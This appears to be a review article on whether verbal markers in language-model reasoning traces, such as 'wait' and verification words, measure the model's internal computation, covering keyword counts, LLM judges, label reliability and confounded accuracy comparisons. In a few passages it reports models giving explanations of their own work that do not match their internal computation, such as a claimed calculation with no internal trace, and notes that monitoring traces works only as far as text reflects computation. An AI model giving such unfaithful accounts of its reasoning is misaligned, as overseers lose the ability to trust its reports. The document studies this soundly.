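# Verbal markers of reasoning as measures of internal computation in language models

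## Background: written reasoning and the computation behind it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a hard question, a recent model usually writes at length before it answers. It restates the problem, works out intermediate results, and often stops with "wait" or "let me check" to review what it has written. The text between the question and the final answer is the chain of thought (CoT), and one complete chain of thought for one question is a trace. In these traces, researchers count verbal markers, which are features of the text that they take as signs of reasoning, such as verification words, second solution paths and comparisons of options. They use the counts to draw conclusions about how the model thinks. The counts may measure the computation behind the answer or only the wording, depending on how text and computation are connected inside the model.

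### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes the vector through a stack of layers, 36 in the small open model Qwen3-8B and 64 in the larger Qwen3-32B. Each layer adjusts the vector, and a token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each new token takes one forward pass, which is a single run through all the layers.

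Earlier tokens enter this process through attention. At each layer, the model computes two more vectors for every token, a key and a value. It compares the newest token with the keys of all earlier tokens and mixes in their values, giving the most weight to the best matches. The keys and values stay in memory, in the KV cache. The model has to go through those of all previous tokens each time it produces a new one (*Hold Onto That Thought*, 2025).

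A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on reasoning mechanisms, collects theoretical results showing that a transformer (the standard architecture) that answers at once cannot solve problems in which the number of sequential steps grows with the input. Writing out intermediate results removes this limit because the next pass can start from them at the first layer, so the depth of the whole computation grows with the length of the chain. This reuse is visible in some attention components, which attend to "Step 4" in the text when the model is about to write "Step 5".

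Written reasoning contributes to a model's computation, but it does not necessarily describe that computation. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) express this difference with a formula in *State over Tokens*. If S₀ is the user's question, M is the model and ⊕ means appending the new token, then each cycle gives S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ). Each cycle therefore has only the sequence so far to work from. They compare this to a person solving a problem whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write down what the next round needs but leave out most of the mental arithmetic, and might use abbreviations that an onlooker misreads.

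Levy and colleagues also give an example without language. A program computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from combinatorics, by reading the terms so far and writing the next: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs every earlier term to compute 42, but those terms don't explain how it did so. A second program could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its record, 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, would be just as useful to the program but would mislead a reader who took the numbers literally. The argument concerns only what is possible, and Levy and colleagues allow that training on ordinary language may push models towards using words in their ordinary sense.

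### The second channel

Through attention, a language model uses the hidden states at earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves. Each state depends on all the text up to that point, so it can hold information that its token does not express.

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separated the information in a model's written text from the information in its hidden states. The researchers trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary after each block, and then drop the block from memory. In one test on Qwen3-8B, they kept the summaries word for word but recomputed their cached states (keys and values) without letting the model attend to the original blocks. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Part of that fall may have come from giving the model states unlike those it was trained on. In a cleaner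 experiment, the researchers hid a random five-digit code in a block and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information out of hidden states, on the cached states of the summary that followed. Although the summary's wording was unrelated to the code, the probe recovered 60–70% of the digits, against 10% by chance. It did no better than chance on a summary that came before the block.

This is consistent with Levy and colleagues, who point out that everything in the cache can be recomputed from the complete text. The complete text determines the hidden states, but a verbal marker is usually only one word or sentence of that text, which is not enough to determine them.

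The extreme case is text with no content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use a row of meaningless dots to solve certain problems that they fail when they must answer immediately. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same ability in two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had not been trained for it. In one task, the models had to solve a small system of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 (the chain runs 51, 102, 81, 243, 164). Adding dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Brauer and colleagues could read the intermediate values from the hidden states at the dots. They then transplanted the cached keys and values at the dots from a source problem into another that differed in the middle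 value. The source problem's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th place among the model's candidates. The transplant changed the output in 35% of pairs, but produced the source problem's answer in only 6%.

The effect has limits. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition. Dots also cannot replace words in general, because of how the layers are arranged. A hidden state at layer 20 is available to later tokens only from layer 21 upwards, so cached information can only move up the layers, and a result can return to the first layer only as a written token. Accordingly, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* puts filler tokens under the same theoretical limit as an immediate answer, which chains of real steps can exceed. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in words, following examples with a fixed format, each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states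 just before the model wrote it, so on that task, at least, the text matched the computation.

### Reasoning models and the "aha moment"

Until about 2024, users mostly got chains of thought by prompting a model to think step by step or by showing it worked examples. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought by default. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples that later models followed. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

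The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). It started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and trained it into an experimental model named R1-Zero. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. A rule-based program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the required tags, but nothing scored the reasoning. The training signal for attempt *i* was its reward rᵢ relative to the group's rewards, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation. The same value applies to every token of the attempt, so a "wait" in a successful trace gets the same training signal as each token in the decisive line of algebra, whether or not it helped.

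During this training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also counted ten "reflective" words chosen by three people (wait, mistake, however, but, retry, error, verify, wrong, evaluate, check), and the count rose five- to seven-fold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one trace DeepSeek published, the model is halfway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek called this an aha moment for the researchers too, and interpreted the rise of "wait" as a distinct change in reasoning patterns.

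The evidence for an "aha moment" in DeepSeek's model is weaker than the phrase suggests. Longer traces can contain more of every word, and "but" and "however" have many uses besides reflection. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at training step 8,200 and attributes a jump in both length and performance to that change. The spikes in "wait" occurred at about the same time. In the part of the "aha moment" trace that DeepSeek published, the model exclaims and then squares both sides of the equation, as it had at the start.

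Researchers nonetheless began using particular words to identify reflection, meaning passages where the model comments on, checks or revises its own earlier reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) noted that R1's reconsiderations often open with "wait" or "alternatively". *SRPO* (2025), a report on another reinforcement-learning run, counted every response with a phrase from its reflection list as an "aha response", found that these became more frequent, and concluded that the model had developed an ability to verify itself. A survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *From System 1 to System 2*, treats "Wait" and "Hold on" in the output of o1 and o3 as small actions that carry out verification.

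Objections arrived within weeks. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) ran DeepSeek's base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that it wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate than its others. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) pointed to a replication of the training that produced a model with complex self-correction but none of the "wait, aha" tone. The wording can also come from the training material. Li and colleagues report that the developers of Marco-o1, an early reasoning model, added a line beginning "Wait! Maybe I made some mistakes!" to the steps from which they built its long reasoning traces. R1, unlike R1-Zero, first learned from thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding thinking. By October 2026, there were enough studies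 locating reflection in base models for *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) to review them. It also traced the word "wait" through the earlier stages of one model's training to find where it enters.

### Four claims that a count can support

Much of the quarrel over the aha moment comes from running together four different claims:

1. The text contains a behaviour.
2. The behaviour goes with better answers.
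3. The written step affects the answer.
4. The text reports the computation.

Suppose a model has to add 36 and 59, and writes this trace:

> Units: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1. Tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Wait, let me check: 95 − 59 = 36. The answer is 95.

The text contains a subtraction that checks the sum and would expose an error. But such checks may not be associated with more accurate answers. If the model mostly checks hard sums, traces with a check will be wrong more often than traces without one.

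Even if traces with a check are right more often over a thousand sums, the check may not affect the answer. Perhaps the model adds it when the sum has gone smoothly, and would answer 95 just as reliably if someone deleted the check. To learn whether a written step affects the answer, one has to change the step and let the model continue. If changing "carry 1" to "carry 0" changes the answer to 85, the model was using the written carry.

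Written reasoning can influence a model's later predictions without making them more accurate. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in Olmo-3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. He blocked attention to individual statements in the reasoning trace and measured how much the model's later predictions changed. Statements about carries had more influence after the second stage, which trains on preferences between answers, than after the first. Their influence was similar after the third stage, which is reinforcement learning. But only the third stage produced traces that improved accuracy, and they did so for every copy of the model that was given them.

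Finally, even if the written carry does affect the answer, the trace could still be a poor report of how the model adds. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added these same two numbers without writing any steps. They found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining its last digit. When asked afterwards how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1. It gave that explanation after answering, whereas a model that writes "carry 1" before answering may well use the 1 it has written. Even then, the trace doesn't show how the model got from 6 + 9 to 15. The hidden states Dalton studied do contain carry information that a probe can read. But when he replaced them with states from a problem with the opposite carry (activation patching), none of 64 test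 pairs gave the answer that a changed carry should produce. He grants that he may have intervened in the wrong places, so the result doesn't settle whether the model uses that information.

A model's written reasoning sometimes accurately reports its internal computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic's researchers found internal features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When Claude had to give the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of that calculation inside the model. A reader could not have told the two cases apart by their vocabulary. Even when a written step is accurate, the model may not use it. In an addition problem, for example, a model might work out the carry internally, write it down correctly, and never refer back to what it wrote.

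### What depends on it

Whether verbal markers reflect internal computation matters most directly for scientific claims. A statement like "reinforcement learning teaches models to verify their work" often rests on a word count, which by itself supports only the claim that the text contains a behaviour. It also matters for training, because developers choose data by what they think good reasoning looks like. If "wait" is only a habit of style, selecting traces for it produces longer output and little else. For oversight, developers and outside evaluators hope to catch a model's bad intentions or faulty methods by reading its traces, and Brauer and colleagues observe that this works only as far as the text reflects the computation. Readers cannot learn anything about the computation from a row of dots, although Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden intermediate values by decoding in 82–94%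 of cases.

### Benchmarks

The experiments use a few standard sets of questions. The choice of set matters because, according to Pan and colleagues, a chain of thought brings large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and often little or no gain on tests of knowledge such as MMLU.

- GSM8K: school-level arithmetic word problems that take several steps.
- MATH-500: 500 competition-style mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty.
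- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 30 hard problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on general and academic knowledge.
- GPQA-Diamond: multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level.
- BIG-Bench Hard: varied tasks, many of them in logic and symbol manipulation, that defeated earlier models until they wrote out their steps.

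## How verification words, paths and comparisons are counted

Even the weakest of the four claims, that a text contains a behaviour, requires a method for finding that behaviour. A researcher has to decide what counts as one reflection, how much text to judge at a time, and whether a program, a language model or a person does the judging. Studies make these choices differently, so two published counts of "reflection" may not be comparable.

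### Keyword lists

The cheapest instrument is a program that searches traces for the words on a list, as DeepSeek did with its ten. Two other lists from 2025 show how far such lists can diverge:

- *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* uses fifteen terms: "double-check", "go over the steps", "check again", "think again" and "verify again"; the verbs reconsider, rethink, recheck, reanalyze, reassess, reexamine and reevaluate; the hyphenated spellings of the last two; and the noun "reevaluation".
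- Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, use seventeen: "wait" and "try again"; "again" after check, think, consider, evaluate or examine; and rethink, recheck, reconsider, reexamine and reevaluate, each with and without a hyphen.

The first list, which has fifteen terms, omits "wait" and "try again" because the researchers were studying base models, whose output often wanders off the subject, and both expressions frequently matched passages where the model was not reviewing anything. Zhu and colleagues kept both in their seventeen-term list. When they ran it over answers to MATH-500 from a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections it detected. The fifteen-term list would miss that word, although it might recover some of the same passages through "double-check", which Zhu and colleagues left out. DeepSeek's own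 ten-word list shares only "wait" with the seventeen-term list and nothing with the fifteen-term list.

A word list also gives higher counts to models that happen to use its terms. In 40,000 base-model responses, the researchers who compiled the fifteen-term list found that Qwen2.5 models used many of the terms, while Llama models favoured "think again" and the DeepSeek family never used "re-evaluate", "re-examine" or "verify again". They suspect that the differences come from the training text. If so, a comparison between model families partly reflects which families' phrases the researchers thought to include.

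Even a carefully chosen phrase can be miscounted. One problem was to find the smallest multiple of 23 that is 4 more than a multiple of 89. The model proposed trying values of a variable in turn, and wrote that if one failed, it would increase the value "and check again". The program counted this as a reflection, but the phrase only describes how to run the search, and the model had not yet produced anything to re-examine.

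### Judges that return a number

An LLM judge, a second language model instructed to label a trace, can in principle recognise a check however it is worded. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for this. Its prompt asked whether a response reflected "at any level", including implicit reflection such as questioning an assumption or considering another approach. The researchers found that this judge also made mistakes. In one case, a model was asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. It tried 496, noted that 3 does not divide it, and moved on to 492. The judge labelled this self-reflection, which the researchers counted as an error. But the model did consider an alternative after rejecting a candidate, so the judge may have applied a loose definition.

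The researchers cross-checked the judge against the keyword list to reduce both kinds of false positive. But the two were not independent, because the judge's prompt included the same fifteen terms as examples of explicit reflection. The researchers also reported results per question, counting a question if any of its eight responses contained a reflection, which alone can inflate the figure. If each response independently had a 10% chance of containing a reflection, about 57% of questions (1 − 0.9⁸) would count.

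Other judges return a number instead of a yes or no. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target: from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. They put four questions to GPT-4o-mini about every trace, each with examples, and asked for the number of distinct occurrences of one behaviour:

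- verification, the checking of intermediate results;
- backtracking, the explicit revision of an approach after finding an error;
- subgoal setting, the division of a problem into manageable steps;
- backward chaining, reasoning from the desired result towards the starting point.

Gandhi and colleagues give "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" as an example of verification. It contains no word from any of the three lists, so the judge can recognise a check that the lists would miss. But the judge can only count checks that appear in the text. Early in reinforcement learning, the small Qwen model they trained wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, without commenting on the failures. They describe this as a move from explicit to implicit checking. A falling count of verifications could therefore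 mean that a model checks less, or that it has stopped putting its checks into words.

### Taxonomies of steps

A taxonomy divides the whole trace into steps and assigns each one a type. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scheme here, with seventeen categories in five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. It splits what a keyword list groups together as reflection into four categories: monitoring one's own work for errors, asking what would have happened otherwise, identifying the cause of a failure, and adjusting the strategy. A change of direction ("branch changing") falls under suggestion, and a comparison of options ("evaluation of alternatives") falls under judgment.

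Their finer division can capture steps that the word lists miss, as one example from a geometry problem shows. At step 160 of the trace, DeepSeek-R1 writes that part of a triangle is supposed to have area 288, while the coordinates give the whole triangle an area of 81. At step 161 it writes "Wait, that's a problem" and concludes that the coordinates were only meant for drawing the figure. At step 163 it starts over. Chen and colleagues label these steps as monitoring, causal attribution and branch changing. Neither the fifteen-term nor the seventeen-term list has an entry that matches step 160, which identifies the contradiction, while "Wait" marks the diagnosis in step 161.

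Every such count depends on the size of a step. Chen and colleagues treat each paragraph as a step, and 82.2% of paragraphs received exactly one label. When they split 100 traces into sentences instead, they got about 1.63 times as many units, but the main patterns stayed broadly the same. For their analysis, they converted each trace's counts into seventeen proportions.

Raw counts and per-token rates can give quite different impressions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a model on traces from which they had deleted two thirds of the reasoning steps. The trained model used 45 times as many reasoning keywords as the original, without a matching gain in accuracy. Its output was also nine times as long, so the increase per token was about fivefold.

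### Paths and comparisons

Solution paths are harder to count than words because they have no fixed form. There are three natural definitions of a path, and each gives a different count.

A count of solution rounds goes up each time the trace reaches a complete answer, even if that answer is the same as before. A model that solves a problem, works through it again and gets the same answer has therefore taken two paths. A count of candidate answers includes only different answers, so it gives the same model one path. A count of branches requires a parsed trace, in which the analyst links each step to the earlier step it continues. The trace forks when the model abandons a line of work and returns to an earlier point, and the number of end points is the number of paths. This count can include attempts that never produced an answer, but it depends on where the parser marks the end of a line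 of work. Li and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, to divide traces wherever it found backtracking, self-validation, reflection or another break in the linear sequence. Dividing traces this way depends on how the judge model identifies the same behaviours that researchers want to count.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition. A judge counts "perspective shifts", which include any move to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach. A change of assumption within a single calculation would raise this count without adding a candidate answer.

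Comparisons can also be counted in several ways. If a trace has a paragraph comparing three options, an analyst may count one passage, three options or three pairs. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six options give fifteen. Chen and colleagues label steps, so a paragraph comparing six options counts the same as one comparing two.

### One trace, several counts

Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and writes this invented trace, with numbers added for reference:

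> (1) Pair the numbers: 1 + 20 = 21, 2 + 19 = 21, and so on. (2) There are 20 pairs, so the sum is 420. (3) That is more than 20 × 20 = 400, which is impossible. (4) Each pair uses two numbers, so there are only 10 pairs, and the sum is 210. (5) Wait, "to 20" could leave out 20 itself, but it normally includes it. (6) Alternatively, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 210. (7) Both methods agree, so the answer is 210.

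The table applies the word lists mechanically. For the other instruments it gives the count that a careful reader would probably reach.

| Instrument | Count | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-term list | 0 | – |
| Seventeen-term list | 1 | "Wait" in sentence 5 |
| DeepSeek's ten words | 2 | "Wait" and "but" in sentence 5 |
| Judge, verifications | 2 | Sentence 3; sentences 6–7 |
| Judge, backtracks | 1 | Sentence 4 |
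| Solution rounds | 3 | Sentences 2, 4 and 6 |
| Different candidate answers | 2 | 420 and 210 |

The location of the hits matters as much as their number. The seventeen-term list and the count of backtracks both give 1, but for different sentences. The model identifies its mistake in sentence 3 and corrects it in sentence 4, but neither sentence contains a word from any list. All the keyword hits are in sentence 5, which briefly expresses doubt about the wording of the question but changes nothing. Over many traces, a keyword count could correlate with the number of real checks even if the keywords were in the wrong sentences. This would have little effect on a comparison of averages, but it would ruin an experiment that deleted the marked sentences to see what they contribute.

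Even in a seven-sentence trace, the number of branches is open to dispute. The trace has three branches if the repair in sentence 4 starts a new one, and two if it continues the pairing method.

### How reliable the labels are

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) reports what happened to one set of labels when the labelling method changed. To test whether written steps affect answers, Jia and Mu took traces in which Google's small open model Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, put an error into one step, cut the trace there and let the model continue. They sorted the continuations into three types: error propagation, in which the model follows the error to a wrong answer; self-correction, in which it identifies the error and recovers; and silent bypass, in which it reaches the right answer as if the error were not there.

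The experimenters first classified the cases with a keyword rule. It counted "wait" or "actually" as self-correction, the reappearance of the original value as bypass, and a wrong answer as propagation. The rule could classify only 59% of the cases, and it made two systematic errors. On MMLU, the inserted text sometimes contained correction words, which the rule counted as the model's own. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the model often continued with the right number without comment, and the rule missed this. When an LLM judge, Claude Haiku, replaced the rule, the share of GSM8K cases classified as bypasses rose from 41% to 94.5%.

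The judge's labels also depended on how its prompt separated correcting an error from bypassing it. If an inserted step gave a price as 7 and the model silently calculated with the correct 3, the main prompt told the judge to count this as an implicit correction. But it also told the judge to record a bypass if the model reached the answer by a completely different route. Jia and Mu ran four versions of the prompt on the same 15,336 continuations, leaving out those already labelled as error propagation. The share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, so the measured rate of self-correction ranged from nearly always to about one time in ten.

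Poor labels can also make a study of hidden states look far better than it is. Jia and Mu trained a probe to predict the three types from Gemma's hidden states. It was right 99.9% of the time with labels from the keyword rule, but the same kind of probe on the same hidden states scored 75.0% with the judge's labels. The rule's labels had depended heavily on which kind of error the researchers inserted, and the probe had learned to detect the kind of error instead of the model's response to it. For comparison, always guessing the most common type would have scored about 67% in their main sample.

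Against this instability stands an impressive level of human agreement. Two annotators independently labelled 500 continuations from written definitions, without seeing the existing labels, and they agreed on 97.4% of them. Raw agreement can mislead, though, when one label is common. If two people each mark 90% of traces "no reflection" at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

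κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what the random markers would score. Jia and Mu's annotators scored 0.93, nearly all the way from chance to perfect agreement. That score implies a chance agreement of about 64%.

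Other studies report lower figures. Chen and colleagues had an LLM label 267,693 of their 277,534 steps, after an automatic procedure had repeatedly rewritten its prompt to reduce disagreements with experts. Its kappa against the experts was 0.811 with all labels pooled, but 0.594 when averaged over categories, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Agreement was low for causal attribution and counterfactual thinking, two of the categories that separate deeper reflection from a routine check. Kim and colleagues used an intraclass correlation because their judge returns numbers; here too, 1 means perfect agreement. For perspective shifts, the correlation was 0.85 between their judge and a second language model, but 0.74 between the judge and a human rater. The judge also agreed more closely with the model than with the human on the other three conversational behaviours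 they counted, so agreement between two models is a poor substitute for a comparison with people.

### Reliable and valid labels

A label is reliable if repeated measurements give the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A keyword program is perfectly reliable because it always returns the same count for the same text, but its labels can still be invalid. For example, it will wrongly count "check again" as verification whenever the phrase describes a search.

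Jia and Mu's annotators agreed closely with each other, but their consensus matched the study's original labels on only 76.0% of the continuations. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, but agreement was similar (76.7%) in a small random part of it. In most disagreements, the study had labelled a continuation as self-correction and the annotators considered it silent bypass. This happened with 86 of the 119 continuations labelled as self-correction. The annotators' labels matched those from the prompt that was strictest about what counts as a correction most often (84%), and those from the prompt used for the main results only 63% of the time.

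On BIG-Bench Hard, the annotators found that 14 of 35 continuations labeled as error propagation had reached the right answer, although the label requires a wrong one. In most of these cases, the program that extracted the answers had picked up a stray letter "A" from the text. The count of error propagation cases was the same under all four prompts because the new prompts were never applied to those cases, so rejudging with new prompts could not have revealed the mistake.

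The annotators' labels are valid as descriptions of what the model wrote, but not necessarily of what it computed. Their instructions told them to record a self-correction if the continuation showed that the model had noticed the error, and they could judge this only from the text. In one case, the inserted step wrongly evaluated "not(True)" as true. Gemma then used the correct value, false, without mentioning the error. It may have processed the error and rejected it, or the error may have had no effect on its calculation. Both would count as silent bypass under the annotators' definition, so two people who follow that definition will agree on the label whichever happened inside the model.

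## What the counts predict about difficulty and accuracy

A reliable and valid label does not show whether the behaviour it marks is associated with better answers. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by comparing the counts with question difficulty and with whether the answer was correct.

### Answers after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted candidate answers instead of words. They gave a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, a question and a trace with numbered lines, and asked it to list every line that states an answer to the question or is only a trivial step away from one. The model needs to recognise which quantity the question asks for, but it doesn't have to solve the problem. Everything between one candidate answer and the next counts as a reflection. Four people checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted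 94% of them. They saw only the lines the model had picked, so they couldn't find answers it had missed.

Kang and colleagues applied the method to 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of competition mathematics problems, including AIME and MATH-500. In over 90% of reflections, the model either stayed correct or repeated the same wrong answer. Usually, less than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

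Part of the 90% comes from how reflection is defined. The extractor was instructed to record an answer each time the trace restated it, even in a closing "therefore". A model that solves a problem once and states the result three times is counted as reflecting twice, with both reflections counted as confirmations.

The gain in accuracy from first to final answers doesn't depend on how often a model repeats itself, but it looks small partly because most first answers were right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% on first answers to 84.7% on final answers, which removed almost a fifth of its errors. On MATH-500 it rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, removing two thirds of the errors, while on AIME 2024 it rose only 0.4 points. Some of these corrections may be artefacts, since a first answer that the extractor misread would count as wrong. But when Kang and colleagues stopped the same model at its first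 candidate answer, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5-point gain from first to final answers.

This method also treats everything before the first candidate answer as forward reasoning, including checks of intermediate steps. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined such local checks and found them more useful. Where a model explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Corrected steps also contributed to a correct final answer more often than the original steps did (20% against 5%).

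Some evidence from outside mathematics suggests that models fail to act on their own criticism. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions for a psychological test, explain why the rejected questions had failed, and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but trying again without reflection would have given about 41% if every new attempt had the same 23% chance of success. Of the new attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as before. The models were prompted to reflect, and the judges, also language models, agreed only moderately with human raters (κ = 0.54).

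### More reflections on easier problems

In the data from Kang and colleagues, counts of reflection mostly fall as problems get harder, although they should rise if models reflect because a problem is hard. Averaged over the eight models, a trace contained 5.6 candidate answers on MATH-500, the easiest set, but 3.7 on AIME 2024 and 3.4 on AIME 2025. The drop was largest for Mistral's Magistral Small, from 9.3 on MATH-500 to 3.9 on AIME 2024. Counts rose slightly for gpt-oss-20B and more for a small model trained on R1's traces, from 2.5 to 3.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty.

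All eight models, however, wrote more tokens after the first answer on both AIME sets than on MATH-500. Qwen3-8B wrote 3,676 such tokens on AIME 2024 and 2,345 on MATH-500, but its candidate answers were about 1,100 tokens apart on AIME 2024 and about 400 apart on MATH-500. A model can rework an easy problem in fewer tokens, and each reworking adds an answer to the count, so the number of reflections depends partly on how many tokens the model needs to produce another answer.

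Counts of individual steps give mixed results too. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) labelled a step as reflective only if it explicitly referred to the model's own reasoning, and found that the frequency of such steps did not reliably follow difficulty. *TRACES* (2026) counted verification and concluding steps separately before and after the first correct answer. In traces that ended correctly, the number before that answer grew with difficulty. A total count also includes the checks a model adds after reaching the answer, so it can hide this relationship.

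### Changes of strategy and the mix of tasks

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the largest study of reflection and accuracy. The researchers trained three small models with the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek's R1-Zero and collected over a million traces during training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues, and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. They looked for shifts, or changes of strategy partway through a trace. They searched automatically for cue phrases such as "wait" or "I was wrong", then used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had materially revised its plan. They counted unclear cases as no shift.

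Shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44% of the time. This seems to show that changing strategy goes with failure, but most of the gap comes from pooling three very different tasks. The numbers of shifts in this table follow from the rates that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro give for each task:

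| Task | Traces | With a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | about 45,800 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | about 8,500 | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | about 1,000 | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| All | 723,200 | about 55,300 | 2.57% | 16.44% |

Rush Hour supplies about 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of those without one, and the model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle either way. To see how much this matters, one can take the accuracies without a shift and weight them by the mix of tasks found among the shifted traces:

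0.83 × 0% + 0.153 × 32.7% + 0.018 × 9.6% ≈ 5.2%

If traces without a shift had the same mix of tasks as traces with one, they would have been right about 5.2% of the time instead of 16.44%, and the accuracy gap would shrink from 13.9 points to 2.6. The smaller figure is still a poor summary, because it averages a task with no gap, one where traces with a shift were wrong much more often, and one where they were wrong less often.

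### Hard problems

The gap within mathematics is large (14.4% versus 32.7%). But problems within one task also differ in difficulty, and a hard problem can cause both doubt and errors.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one 100 times each. It gets the easy one right 90% of the time and writes "wait" in 10 traces. It gets the hard one right 20% of the time and writes "wait" in 60 traces. Within each problem, traces with and without "wait" are equally accurate. Of the 70 traces with "wait", 9 on the easy problem and 12 on the hard one are right, which is 30%. Of the 130 traces without it, 81 on the easy problem and 8 on the hard one are right, which is 68%. Overall accuracy is therefore 38 points lower in traces with "wait", although the word has no effect on accuracy.

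d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro dealt with this by using problem fixed effects, a regression method that gives every problem its own baseline and so compares attempts at the same problem. In mathematics, a shift then went with about 8 points lower accuracy, against 18 in the raw comparison. More than half of the raw gap therefore seems to come from differences between problems. In crosswords the apparent benefit fell from 10.5 points to 3.3 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The two larger models, tested only on mathematics, gave estimates of 8 and 5 points lower.

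The size of the loss varies with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The 8-point figure pools traces from four temperatures and all stages of training. Separate estimates for each temperature, adjusted for training stage, put the loss at about 6 points at temperature 0.7, 1 point at 0.3, and less than half a point at the two lowest settings. The mathematics prompt also allowed only 750 tokens. A model that abandons its first approach halfway has less room to finish the second, so the limit could have caused some changes of strategy to fail.

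Cue phrases alone predicted failure less strongly than changes of plan identified by GPT-4o. At temperature 0.7, mathematics traces with any cue phrase were correct 26% of the time, compared with 30% for those without one. Traces that GPT-4o also classified as containing a real change of plan were correct 16% of the time.

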